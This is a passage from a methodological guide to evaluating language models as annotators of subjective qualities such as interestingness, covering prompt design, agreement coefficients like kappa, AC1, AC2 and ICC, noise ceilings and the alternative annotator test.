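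The method needs access to the probability a model gives each score, which companies often restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the API left out at least one score's probability for more than 90% of texts. The method also helps little when a model gives nearly all the probability to one score, as Llama 3.3 70B often did.

These studies don't show that scores would work better than pairs for interestingness, because Licht and colleagues studied qualities of political texts, and Abdullahu and Grabner didn't try a numerical score. Their yes-or-no question failed because it allowed only two answers and nearly everyone gave the same one. A scale from 1 to 9 might have separated the pictures, and one score per picture would have taken 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. For a new task, it makes sense to try both scores and pairs on a small sample that people have already judged.

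### How long the scale should be

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of numbers matters. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of two sentences to grading summaries. Every scale allowed fractions. The students used the different scales about a week apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

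The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set runs higher or is more spread out. Comparing the students' average score with the models' average gave these results:

| Scale | Students and models, all six tasks | Students and GPT-4o, all six tasks | Students and models, summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.582 |
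| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.463 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.567 |

The shortest scale was best overall, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is small enough that another 150 items could reverse it. The 0-to-10 scale was best for open-ended chatbot answers, and the 0-to-100 scale was best for sentence meaning.

The poor result for 0 to 10 is odd, since both a shorter and a longer scale did better. The students may be part of the explanation. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. With so few raters, one or two people using the 0-to-10 scale unusually could account for much of the difference.

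There is firmer evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable, especially on subjective tasks. Li and colleagues converted every score to a common range and compared each model's scores across scales. Agreement averaged around 0.94 on sentence meaning, but only between about 0.73 and 0.82 on summaries and open-ended answers. Halving a score out of ten therefore doesn't give the score the model would have given out of five. A team that changes its scale halfway through a project should relabel the earlier items.

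The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores may affect which one the model chooses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats scoring as a choice from a list of options, and tests for position bias by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in every position. It also rotates the order of the criteria when a prompt asks about several at once.

### Examples and criteria

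A score of 4 means little unless annotators have a similar idea of what a 4 looks like. A reference scale gives them a shared standard for the scores. Ranade's 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*, compared people's and models' ratings of how formal a text was, with and without such a scale. Both people and models did significantly better with it, though the models still tended to err towards calling texts formal.

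Examples can provide some of the same help as a reference scale. Five randomly chosen examples raised the correlation for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model from 0.63 to 0.81 when it scored fear of immigration in survey answers. Licht and colleagues also tried choosing examples to represent particular points on the scale, but this brought no consistent further gain. This is compatible with Ranade's result, because Ranade compared a reference scale with no scale, while Licht and colleagues compared one set of examples with another. Having some shared standard seems to matter more than exactly where the examples fall on the scale.

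Written criteria can raise agreement more sharply. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) had people and GPT-4 label 400 tweets as toxic or not. Hou first asked only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive, then added detailed criteria, under which a tweet was toxic only if it was both aggressive and aimed at somebody else. Annotators added up points for aggression: one for an insult and half for something that intensified it, such as a rhetorical question. The prompts for GPT-4 also included examples.

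| Who is compared | Agreement without criteria | Agreement with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one annotator | 62.75% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 and the other annotator | 73.75% | 89.5% |
| The two annotators | 76.5% | 92.5% |

More tweets received the same label, and agreement beyond chance also increased. Cohen's kappa, which measures this and is 0 when there is none, rose from 0.20 and 0.28 to 0.53 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

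However, the human labels changed as well. The second-round annotators were two trained linguistics students who followed the criteria, whereas the first pair had included a marketing student. Hou found that annotators using the criteria agreed with those who weren't on only 66% to 76% of tweets. The criteria had changed which tweets counted as toxic, so that swearing aimed at nobody, for example, no longer counted.

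For toxicity this can be an improvement, because a website may want to enforce a rule consistently and avoid penalising slang. But if a rubric says that an interesting fact must be new and specific, annotators who follow it will agree more with a model that follows it too, and both may be wrong about what readers enjoy. A better test would give the criteria only to the model and compare its labels with the reactions of people who had never seen the criteria. Hou's experiment doesn't show what the result would be.

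### Asking for reasons

Abdullahu and Grabner's prompt asked GPT-4o to answer in one word and then explain the choice in one sentence. The explanation came too late to affect the answer but was useful for checking the model. Llama 3.2 often chose the first picture and then described the second, which showed that its choices were unreliable, so Abdullahu and Grabner left Llama out of the pairwise results.

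The reasons were less useful for comparing GPT-4o with people. Many workers wrote only "nice", "beautiful" or "good", while GPT-4o wrote full sentences about composition and emotion. Where people called a picture cute, GPT-4o tended to mention the emotion in it. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o judged the pictures differently or just wrote more.

Asking for the reason first lets the model work through the rubric before answering, but it can make a score worse. Licht and colleagues avoided step-by-step reasoning because earlier research found that it can collapse the spread of probabilities across the scale. After writing an argument for a 7, a model is likely to put nearly all the probability on 7, so the weighted average adds nothing.

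Many newer models reason before they answer unless the researcher turns this off. Both Norman et al. and Li et al. turned it off, so their figures may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

### Settings to record

Small changes in the setup can change the labels, so a researcher should keep the full prompt along with these settings:

- The exact model version, the date of the run and whether reasoning was on. Abdullahu and Grabner give theirs as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A general name such as "GPT-4o" isn't enough, and Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without saying so.
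- The temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Li and colleagues found that temperature made little difference to two models' overall agreement with people, so a setting can make individual labels less stable without changing the headline figure.
- The order of the items, whether the model saw each pair both ways, how many answers changed, and what the researcher did with those pairs.
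- The number of runs per item and the rule for combining them, such as a majority vote. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, with caching turned off so that the software doesn't simply return a stored answer.

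## Measuring agreement

Researchers report agreement between a model and people as a percentage, a kappa, an intraclass correlation or a rank correlation, which can give very different impressions of the same labels. For example, GPT-4's 44% on the cooking facts is well below the roughly 81% that an annotator could get by calling every fact interesting. Comparing these figures requires knowing what each measure counts as agreement and how much agreement would occur by chance.

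### Percent agreement

When a model and a person (or a majority of people) label the same $n$ items as interesting or not, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Model: interesting | Model: not interesting |
|---|---|---|
| **People: interesting** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **People: not interesting** | $c$ | $d$ |

Percent agreement is the share of items in the two matching cells:

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{n}$$

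Percent agreement is easy to understand and works for any set of categories, but it treats every disagreement as equally serious and doesn't account for agreement by chance. Klein (2018) points out in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* that annotators who are unsure may pick a label at random, and when there are few labels, they will often pick the same one.

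Chance can account for much of the agreement between two annotators. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example of two observers who agreed on 68% of cases even though their ratings were unrelated. Two annotators who each say yes to a random 80% of items would agree equally often, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

The two cooking experts' agreement on novelty was also 0.68. Vedula and colleagues call this "inter-annotator agreement" without naming the formula. A kappa of 0.68 would mean the experts agreed far more often than chance would predict, but if the figure is a plain percentage and each expert called about 80% of the facts new, they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

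### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let $p$ be the share of items that people call interesting and $g$ the share that the model does. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

$$p_e = pg + (1-p)(1-g)$$

and kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

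Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. With more than two categories, $p_e$ is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one annotator put in that category times the share the other put there.

Two invented sets of 100 facts show how much the base rate matters. The model makes ten errors in each.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
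|---|---|---|
| Both say interesting | 45 | 89 |
| Only people say interesting | 5 | 5 |
| Only the model says interesting | 5 | 5 |
| Both say not interesting | 45 | 1 |
| **Percent agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50% | 88.7% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the lopsided set, people found six facts dull, and the model labeled only one of them dull. Labeling every fact interesting would have given 94% agreement, which is higher than the model's 90%.

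Many statisticians see results like this as a flaw in kappa. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table of 125 cases in which two raters agreed 94.4% of the time. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that uses the average of the two raters' yes rates for both, is −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests. However, the raters never agreed on a negative case. They may have been good at recognising negatives, but the table contains no evidence of it.

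Kappa becomes unstable when one label is rare. If the model had caught two more of the six dull facts in the lopsided set, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.39. Six facts provide little information, whichever formula is used. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can recognise dull facts should include more of them in the test set and report that its base rate differs from the full collection's.

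### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's alternative, AC1, starts from a different idea of luck. Kappa's chance term treats all the labels as if they were unrelated. Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on some items, and that agreement is lucky only when at least one of them is guessing. The derivation has three steps:

1. If a guess is like tossing a fair coin, the annotators agree half the time when one or both of them guess.
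2. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split. With $\pi = (p+g)/2$ as the average yes rate, the estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same.
3. Multiplying the two gives the chance term, which replaces $p_e$ in the formula for kappa:

$$p_e^{AC1} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

For the balanced set above, AC1 and kappa are both 0.80, but for the lopsided set, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.11.

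Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is also the probability that two independent annotators with the same yes rate $\pi$ will disagree. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the split between yes and no becomes more uneven, while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those yes rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

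The disagreement is mostly about what an annotator does when unsure. Gwet's assumption that unsure annotators guess at random may suit a doctor who is certain about most patients and guesses on a few. It is a poor fit for interestingness, because a model that isn't distinguishing between items may default to yes, as GPT-4o appeared to do with photographs. AC1 counts most of the resulting agreement as genuine. On the cooking facts, an annotator that labeled every fact "interesting" would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.77.

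For yes-or-no labels of interestingness, then, kappa is the safer main measure. Anyone who also reports AC1 shouldn't describe it with the popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one set of diagnoses with 89% agreement had a kappa of 0.44, which is "moderate" on that scale, and an AC1 of 0.87, which would be "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

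### Krippendorff's alpha and more than two annotators

With three or more annotators, the usual approach is to count pairs. If four of five people call a photograph interesting, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that photograph is 60%. In general, if $r_{ik}$ people give item $i$ the label $k$ and $r_i$ people label it altogether, the average over $n$ items is

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r_i(r_i-1)}$$

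Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all labels in category $k$. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same chance term and a small-sample adjustment. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, rewrites it in the form of kappa. With $N$ labels in total and none missing,

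$$\alpha = \frac{p_o' - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_o' = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)p_o + \frac{1}{N}$$

Alpha also handles missing labels, which is useful because few crowd workers label every item. It leaves out items with only one label and, in Gwet's version, gives more weight to items with more labels.

Alpha pools everyone's labels, so it treats the annotators as interchangeable. If one says yes much more often than the others, alpha counts that as disagreement, whereas Cohen's kappa partly adjusts for it. Alpha also falls when the base rate is lopsided, for the same reason as kappa.

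A single alpha for a model and people together can hide the model's disagreement with the people. With five people and one model, only five of the 15 pairs include the model, so the coefficient could be fairly high because the people agree with each other. It is clearer to calculate one figure for agreement among the people and another for the model's agreement with the human reference label.

When the labels are spread fairly evenly, the choice of coefficient matters much less. In an example Gwet reanalyses, four observers sorted 12 items into five categories. Alpha was 0.74, Fleiss' kappa 0.76 and AC1 0.78. The 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.42 to 1, so having only 12 items created far more uncertainty than the choice of coefficient did.

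### What 44% agreement means

The figures that Vedula and colleagues published give a range for GPT-4's kappa, but calculating it exactly would require the model's two-by-two table.

If we again assume that the 75 facts resembled the full set, people found 80.8% of them interesting, the same share as in the full set (606 out of 750). This may be wrong, because the 606 came from the weighted score, while the 44% appears to refer to the overall verdict, which may have had a different yes rate.

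Let $c$ be the share of facts that only GPT-4 found interesting. The two annotators disagreed on 56% of the facts, so only people found the other $56\% - c$ interesting. The remaining cells follow from the totals:

| | GPT-4: interesting | GPT-4: not interesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: interesting** | $24.8\% + c$ | $56\% - c$ | 80.8% |
| **People: not interesting** | $c$ | $19.2\% - c$ | 19.2% |
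| **Total** | $24.8\% + 2c$ | $75.2\% - 2c$ | 100% |

No cell can be negative, so $c$ is between 0 and 19.2%. GPT-4 must therefore have called between 25% and 63% of the facts interesting. Kappa falls steadily as that share rises, so its limits are at the two ends:

| | $c = 0$ | $c = 19.2\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's yes rate | 24.8% | 63.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 34.5% | 58.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | −0.34 |
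| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Gwet's AC1 | −0.12 | 0.06 |

Kappa and AC1 rank the two cases in opposite order, the reversal Vach and Gerke describe. Kappa is above zero only if GPT-4 called fewer than about 40% of the facts interesting.

The upper limit on kappa doesn't depend on the assumed base rate. The chance term can be rewritten as

$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p+g-1)^2 - (p-g)^2\right]$$

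The annotators agreed on 44% of the yes-or-no labels, so their yes rates can differ by at most the 56% on which they disagreed, or $|p - g| \le 0.56$. That makes $p_e$ at least $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.56^2 = 0.343$, and kappa at most 0.15, whatever the base rate was.

The 95% confidence interval for the agreement is 33% to 55%. Even at 55%, the highest possible kappa would be 0.25, so GPT-4's labels were clearly no replacement for the experts'.

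These results don't rule out that GPT-4 had some sense of what was interesting. When $c = 0$, people disagreed with GPT-4 only about facts it didn't call interesting. GPT-4 could have ranked all 75 facts exactly as people would and used a stricter cut-off. Scores would have helped to settle the question, because they contain information about the order of the facts as well as the cut-off.

### Ordered scores: weighted kappa and AC2

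On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that gives a 4 where people gave a 5 has done better than one that gives a 1. Plain kappa treats both as complete misses. Weighted kappa gives partial credit, using a weight $w_{kl}$ for each pair of scores $k$ and $l$. The usual weights are

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{|k-l|}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}\right)^{m}$$

where $m = 1$ gives linear weights and $m = 2$ quadratic ones. On a five-point scale, a miss by one point earns a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. If $p_{kl}$ is the share of items that receive $k$ from one annotator and $l$ from the other, and $p_k$ and $g_l$ are how often each annotator uses those scores, then

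$$p_o = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_{kl}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\,p_k\,g_l$$

and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. Alpha can use the same kind of weights. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted, alpha-like coefficients may suit many language tasks better than the more common kappa-like ones, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

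The weights also depend on which scores count as part of the scale. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* used a five-grade scale, but the raters never gave the top two grades. With quadratic weights, a one-grade disagreement got a weight of 0.9375 on the full scale but 0.75 on the three grades used. Models often use only a few of the available scores when they rate interestingness, so the same choice arises between the full scale and the scores used. The sensible default is the full scale offered in the prompt.

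AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. It uses the weighted $p_o$, but its chance term is different. For $q$ possible scores, Gwet defines it as

$$p_e^{AC2} = \frac{T_w}{q(q-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\pi_k(1-\pi_k), \qquad T_w = \sum_{k,l} w_{kl}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the average share of annotators who give an item the score $k$. With more than two annotators, $p_o$ is again an average over pairs, with partial credit for near misses.

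This definition is worth having because AC2 appears in one of the few large studies of interestingness, and the formula printed there is wrong. Tan, Parvatham and colleagues (2025), in *IntrEx*, had language learners rate messages from online English lessons from 0 to 4 for interest, then compared models' ratings with theirs. They print AC2 as

$$1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} f_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} e_{ij}}$$

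where $f_{ij}$ is how often a pair of scores occurs and $e_{ij}$ is how often it would occur if the ratings were unrelated. Beside it they print linear weights that equal 1 for a perfect match. With those weights, perfect agreement makes the top of the fraction 1 and the bottom less than 1, so the result is negative.

*The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* gives the general form, which subtracts the observed and expected agreement from 1 before dividing:

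$$1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Making that correction to the printed formula would produce weighted kappa, because $e_{ij}$ assumes unrelated ratings and AC2 does not.

The published scores are probably still sound. Tan and colleagues also scored random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, against people's ratings and reported an AC2 of 0.349. The printed formula would give unrelated ratings a score of about 0, while Gwet's formula would give 0.39 if people's ratings had the same spread as the random numbers. The reported score is close enough to 0.39 to suggest that the software used the right definition.

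GPT-4 scored 0.442 and GPT-4o scored 0.466, compared with 0.349 for random numbers. GPT-4o therefore covered about 18% of the distance from the random score to perfect agreement. The same score would be nearly halfway to perfect agreement on a scale where 0 meant chance.

### Correlation, and the offset it hides

For numerical scores, many studies report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, $x_i$ and $y_i$, follow a straight line:

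$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation applies the formula for Pearson's correlation to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the items. It is less sensitive to one extreme score and doesn't need the relationship to be a straight line. Tied items, which are common when a model uses only a few scores, each get the average of the ranks they span.

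Neither one measures whether the scores match. Consider five invented facts on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Fact | People's average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 6 |

Both correlations are exactly 1, although the model never gives the same score as people. If a team shows users only the facts that score 6 or more, it would show C, D and E using people's scores, but only E using the model's.

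The offset would do no harm in a voice assistant that picks the best of several facts, because only their order matters. But it would cause a filter with a fixed cut-off to remove two of the three facts people liked.

Correlations also depend on which items are rated. Adding facts that everybody finds fascinating and facts that everybody finds dull usually raises the correlation, even if the model is no better at judging the ones in between. Two studies with different items can therefore report different correlations for equally good models.

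The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take an offset into account. It divides the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between items ($\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$), differences in how high each annotator scores overall ($\sigma^2_{\text{annotators}}$), and everything else ($\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$). The version for absolute agreement is

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotators}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

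For the five facts above, the three parts are 2.5, 2 and 0, which gives an ICC of 0.56. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves out the annotators' part and gives 1. A paper that reports an ICC should name the version, so that readers know whether an offset between annotators lowers the figure. It should also say whether the figure describes one annotator's scores or the average of several, because averaging reduces the error and raises the ICC.

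The ICC usually assumes the error is about the same size across the scale. Like a correlation, it falls when the items are all similar, because the real differences between them are then small relative to the error.

### Which measure fits which labels

| Kind of label | Two annotators | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa |
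| A few ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Alpha with weights |
| Fine-grained scores, such as 0 to 100 | ICC for absolute agreement | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Rankings | Spearman's correlation | Average Spearman's correlation over all pairs |

AC1 and AC2 can accompany the measures in the first two rows. For yes-or-no labels, percent agreement should accompany any of these measures because readers understand it most easily.

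Kappa is simpler to calculate for a choice between two items. If the order of each pair is random, people will choose the first item about half the time, so the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is $2p_o - 1$. Abdullahu and Grabner found 66.2% agreement between GPT-4o and people on pairs of photographs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.32. The estimate of 60% for all pairs, including those where GPT-4o's answer depended on the order, corresponds to about 0.20. Their yes-or-no results can't be converted in the same way, because the published yes rates seem to cover only the photographs with consistent labels.

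### What to report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full table of label counts, with the model's labels in the columns and people's in the rows. For yes-or-no labels, the table has four numbers, from which a reader can calculate both base rates and every two-annotator coefficient described here. Studies with more than two annotators should also make the individual labels available.

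The table also lets readers catch mistakes. Hou lists an AC1 of −0.26 for one annotator against the tweets' original labels, with 51% agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5. With 51% agreement, AC1 therefore can't be below about 0.02, so the −0.26 must be some other quantity.

The study should report the base rates, percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure next to the table. It should name the exact version of the chance-corrected measure and any weights used, and give the result for an annotator that always chooses the most common label.

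Every coefficient also needs an interval, and some software calculates it wrongly. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, found that researchers often use a standard error from 1979 that is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance. In a simulation with 50 items, intervals based on it contained the true value 56% of the time instead of 95%. Gwet's replacement reached 94.9%. It calculates a value $\kappa_i^*$ for each item, which is that item's contribution to kappa after adjusting for its effect on the chance term, and uses how much those values vary:

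$$\text{variance} = \frac{1-f}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\kappa_i^* - \kappa)^2$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the whole collection that the annotators labelled, and it can be set to 0 for a large collection. The 75 cooking facts were a tenth of the 750, so an interval meant to describe only those 750 would be about 5% narrower than one calculated with $f = 0$.

This kind of interval reflects the uncertainty from the choice of items, but not from the choice of annotators. Annotators of interestingness nearly always stand in for a wider audience, and a different panel might have given a different result. Klein describes a method that leaves out each annotator in turn and measures how much the coefficient changes. It needs at least three annotators, so it can't be used for the cooking facts, which had only two.

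## How much agreement is enough: people's agreement with each other as the yardstick

In the study by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o had an AC2 of 0.466, with partial credit for near misses. A researcher can't decide from that score alone whether to use the model's ratings, because people might agree with each other no better than that, and a program that never read the messages might do nearly as well.

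### Lesson chats rated by language learners

The messages came from one-to-one English lessons in online chatrooms. Tan and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and accepted only people who had learned English as a second language. A native speaker might find a simple explanation dull because they had never needed it.

Three people rated each conversation for interest, from 0 to 4. For single messages ("turns"), each rater played either the teacher or the student and rated the other side. Raters had to answer in that role rather than as themselves, so the ratings are partly guesses about someone else's interest. The raters' own level of English still seems to have affected the ratings, which were higher when it matched the learner's.

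Agreement was low in the first trials, so Tan and colleagues showed raters a "boring" version beside each message, written by GPT-4o with the same content. For example, "it's break-broke-broken" became a full sentence listing the correct verb forms. This gave raters a similar idea of what "boring" meant. It may also have drawn their attention to a message's wording and away from its subject, since the subject was the same in both versions.

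With the anchors in place, the raters' agreement with one another (AC2) was 0.40 for single turns and 0.58 for sequences, which are longer stretches of a lesson with one purpose, such as an exercise or a goodbye. Tan and colleagues suggest that interest builds up over several messages. Raters of single turns also often gave the same score many times in a row and got tired.

Payment may also explain part of the difference. Raters of sequences earned an extra £3 each if their group of three reached an AC2 of 0.5, but raters of turns had no such bonus. Some raters of sequences may have given the score they expected the others in their group to give.

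### What a rater could score without reading

Tan and colleagues compared each model's ratings of single turns with the average of the three people's ratings, rounded to a whole number:

| Rater | AC2 with people's average |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.349 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.365 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 |
| GPT-4o | 0.466 |
| Two small models fine-tuned on people's ratings of sequences | 0.514 |

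The random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, are a weak baseline because AC2 tends to be higher for raters who stay near the middle of the scale. A program that rated every message 2 would probably have scored higher than every model in the table.

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose people's averages also followed a bell curve centred on 2. A standard deviation of 1.12 would then reproduce the published 0.349 for random numbers. About 34% of the averages would round to 2, 48% would be one point away and 18% two points away. With credits of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, a program that always answered 2 would have an observed agreement of 0.79. AC2's chance term would be 0.39, so its score would be

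$$\frac{0.79 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.66$$

The same calculation works for random numbers with a narrower spread:

| Ratings given without reading | Estimated AC2 |
|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 1 | 0.35 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.7 | 0.46 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Always 2 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o could therefore have scored 0.466, and the fine-tuned models 0.514, with random guesses that were slightly closer to the middle than the random numbers were. These are estimates, because the real averages won't follow a bell curve exactly and the published scores are averages over many rating tasks. They don't show that the models were guessing, but AC2 can't rule it out. Weighted kappa could, because it gives a score of 0 to a rater who always answers 2.

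Message length would make another good baseline. The number of words had the strongest link with people's ratings of any feature that Tan and colleagues tested on single turns. Ratings rose with length up to a point, then fell. A model is of little use if it can't predict people's ratings better than a formula based on word count, even if it explains its own ratings well.

People's agreement with each other should also be compared with a chance baseline. Three people rating at random with the same spread as those averages would have an AC2 of about 0.31, not far below the actual 0.40. If they used all five scores equally often, it would be 0. Tan and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so anyone can find the right baseline by shuffling them among the messages and recalculating AC2. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in language, ran this check on its human ratings. The reliability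 of an average of eight ratings was between 0.72 and 0.84, and in 95% of shuffles it was below 0.13.

### One person or an average

GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.442 and people's agreement with each other was 0.40, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.40 is agreement between individuals, while the 0.442 is agreement between GPT-4 and an average of three people's ratings. An average is easier to match because it is steadier than one person's rating, so the higher figure doesn't mean GPT-4 agreed with people better than they agreed with each other.

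The noise ceiling is the highest agreement a predictor can be expected to reach, given how much people disagree. Researchers usually estimate it for correlations by splitting the raters in half:

1. For each item, divide the raters at random into two equal groups and average each group's ratings.
2. Calculate the correlation $r$ between the two sets of averages.
3. Each average uses only half the raters, so $r$ is too low for the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it to $R = 2r/(1+r)$, the reliability of the full average.
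4. Take the square root of $R$.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) notes that researchers usually repeat this for many random splits and average the corrected values before taking the square root.

The square root comes from treating each observed average $Y$ as a true score $T$ plus unrelated noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in $Y$ that comes from $T$, or $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_Y^2$. A perfect predictor would give $T$ itself, and its correlation with the observed averages would be

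$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{R}$$

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used this method on 3,669 ratings of how safe places looked in pictures. The two halves had a correlation of only 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of about 0.72 (the paper gives 0.737). The model's correlation with people was 0.262, a little over a third of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its shortfall from 1.

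The ceiling depends heavily on how many people are in the average. If one person's rating has reliability $R_1$, the average of $n$ people has

$$R_n = \frac{n R_1}{1 + (n-1)R_1}$$

A single safety rating had a reliability of 0.138. A perfect predictor would therefore correlate at 0.37 with one person's ratings, 0.57 with the average of three people's and 0.73 with the average of seven. Two studies of equally good models could report very different correlations just because one averaged ratings from more people.

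A model can fall well short of the ceiling and still do better than a person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compared the two standards for ratings of how fluently people spoke a second language. The average of 80 raters was so stable that a perfect predictor could reach 0.99, while one trained rater reached only about 0.6. A model at 0.8 would be clearly better than one more rater, though still far below the ceiling.

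Papers also calculate the ceiling differently. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reached at least 98% of the human ceiling in predicting how pleasant a picture made people feel, but only 56% to 68% for arousal (how strongly the picture stirred them). That ceiling is the correlation between the two halves, without the square root. For arousal in one collection it was 0.69, whereas the method above would give at least 0.83, which would lower the model's percentage. The weak result on arousal suggests that models may also struggle with interestingness, which is probably closer to arousal than to pleasantness.

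The model's inconsistency can lower the achievable score too. To account for this, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studied ratings of how authentic images looked, took the square root of the product of the human ratings' reliability and the model's.

All these formulas treat disagreement between people as noise around one true score, but for interestingness, much of that disagreement comes from real differences in taste or knowledge. The ceiling applies to a model that gives every reader the same prediction. A model given information about the individual reader could exceed it.

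### The alternative annotator test

A researcher deciding whether to hire another annotator or use a model needs to know which would better represent the group. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to have labelled the same set of items, usually 50 to 100.

1. Leave out one person.
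2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches that of the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining people's scores instead.
3. Count how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, $\varepsilon$.
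5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have labelled some facts as interesting or not, and the test leaves out Ana:

| Fact | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model | Closer to Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | tie |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | model |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | tie |
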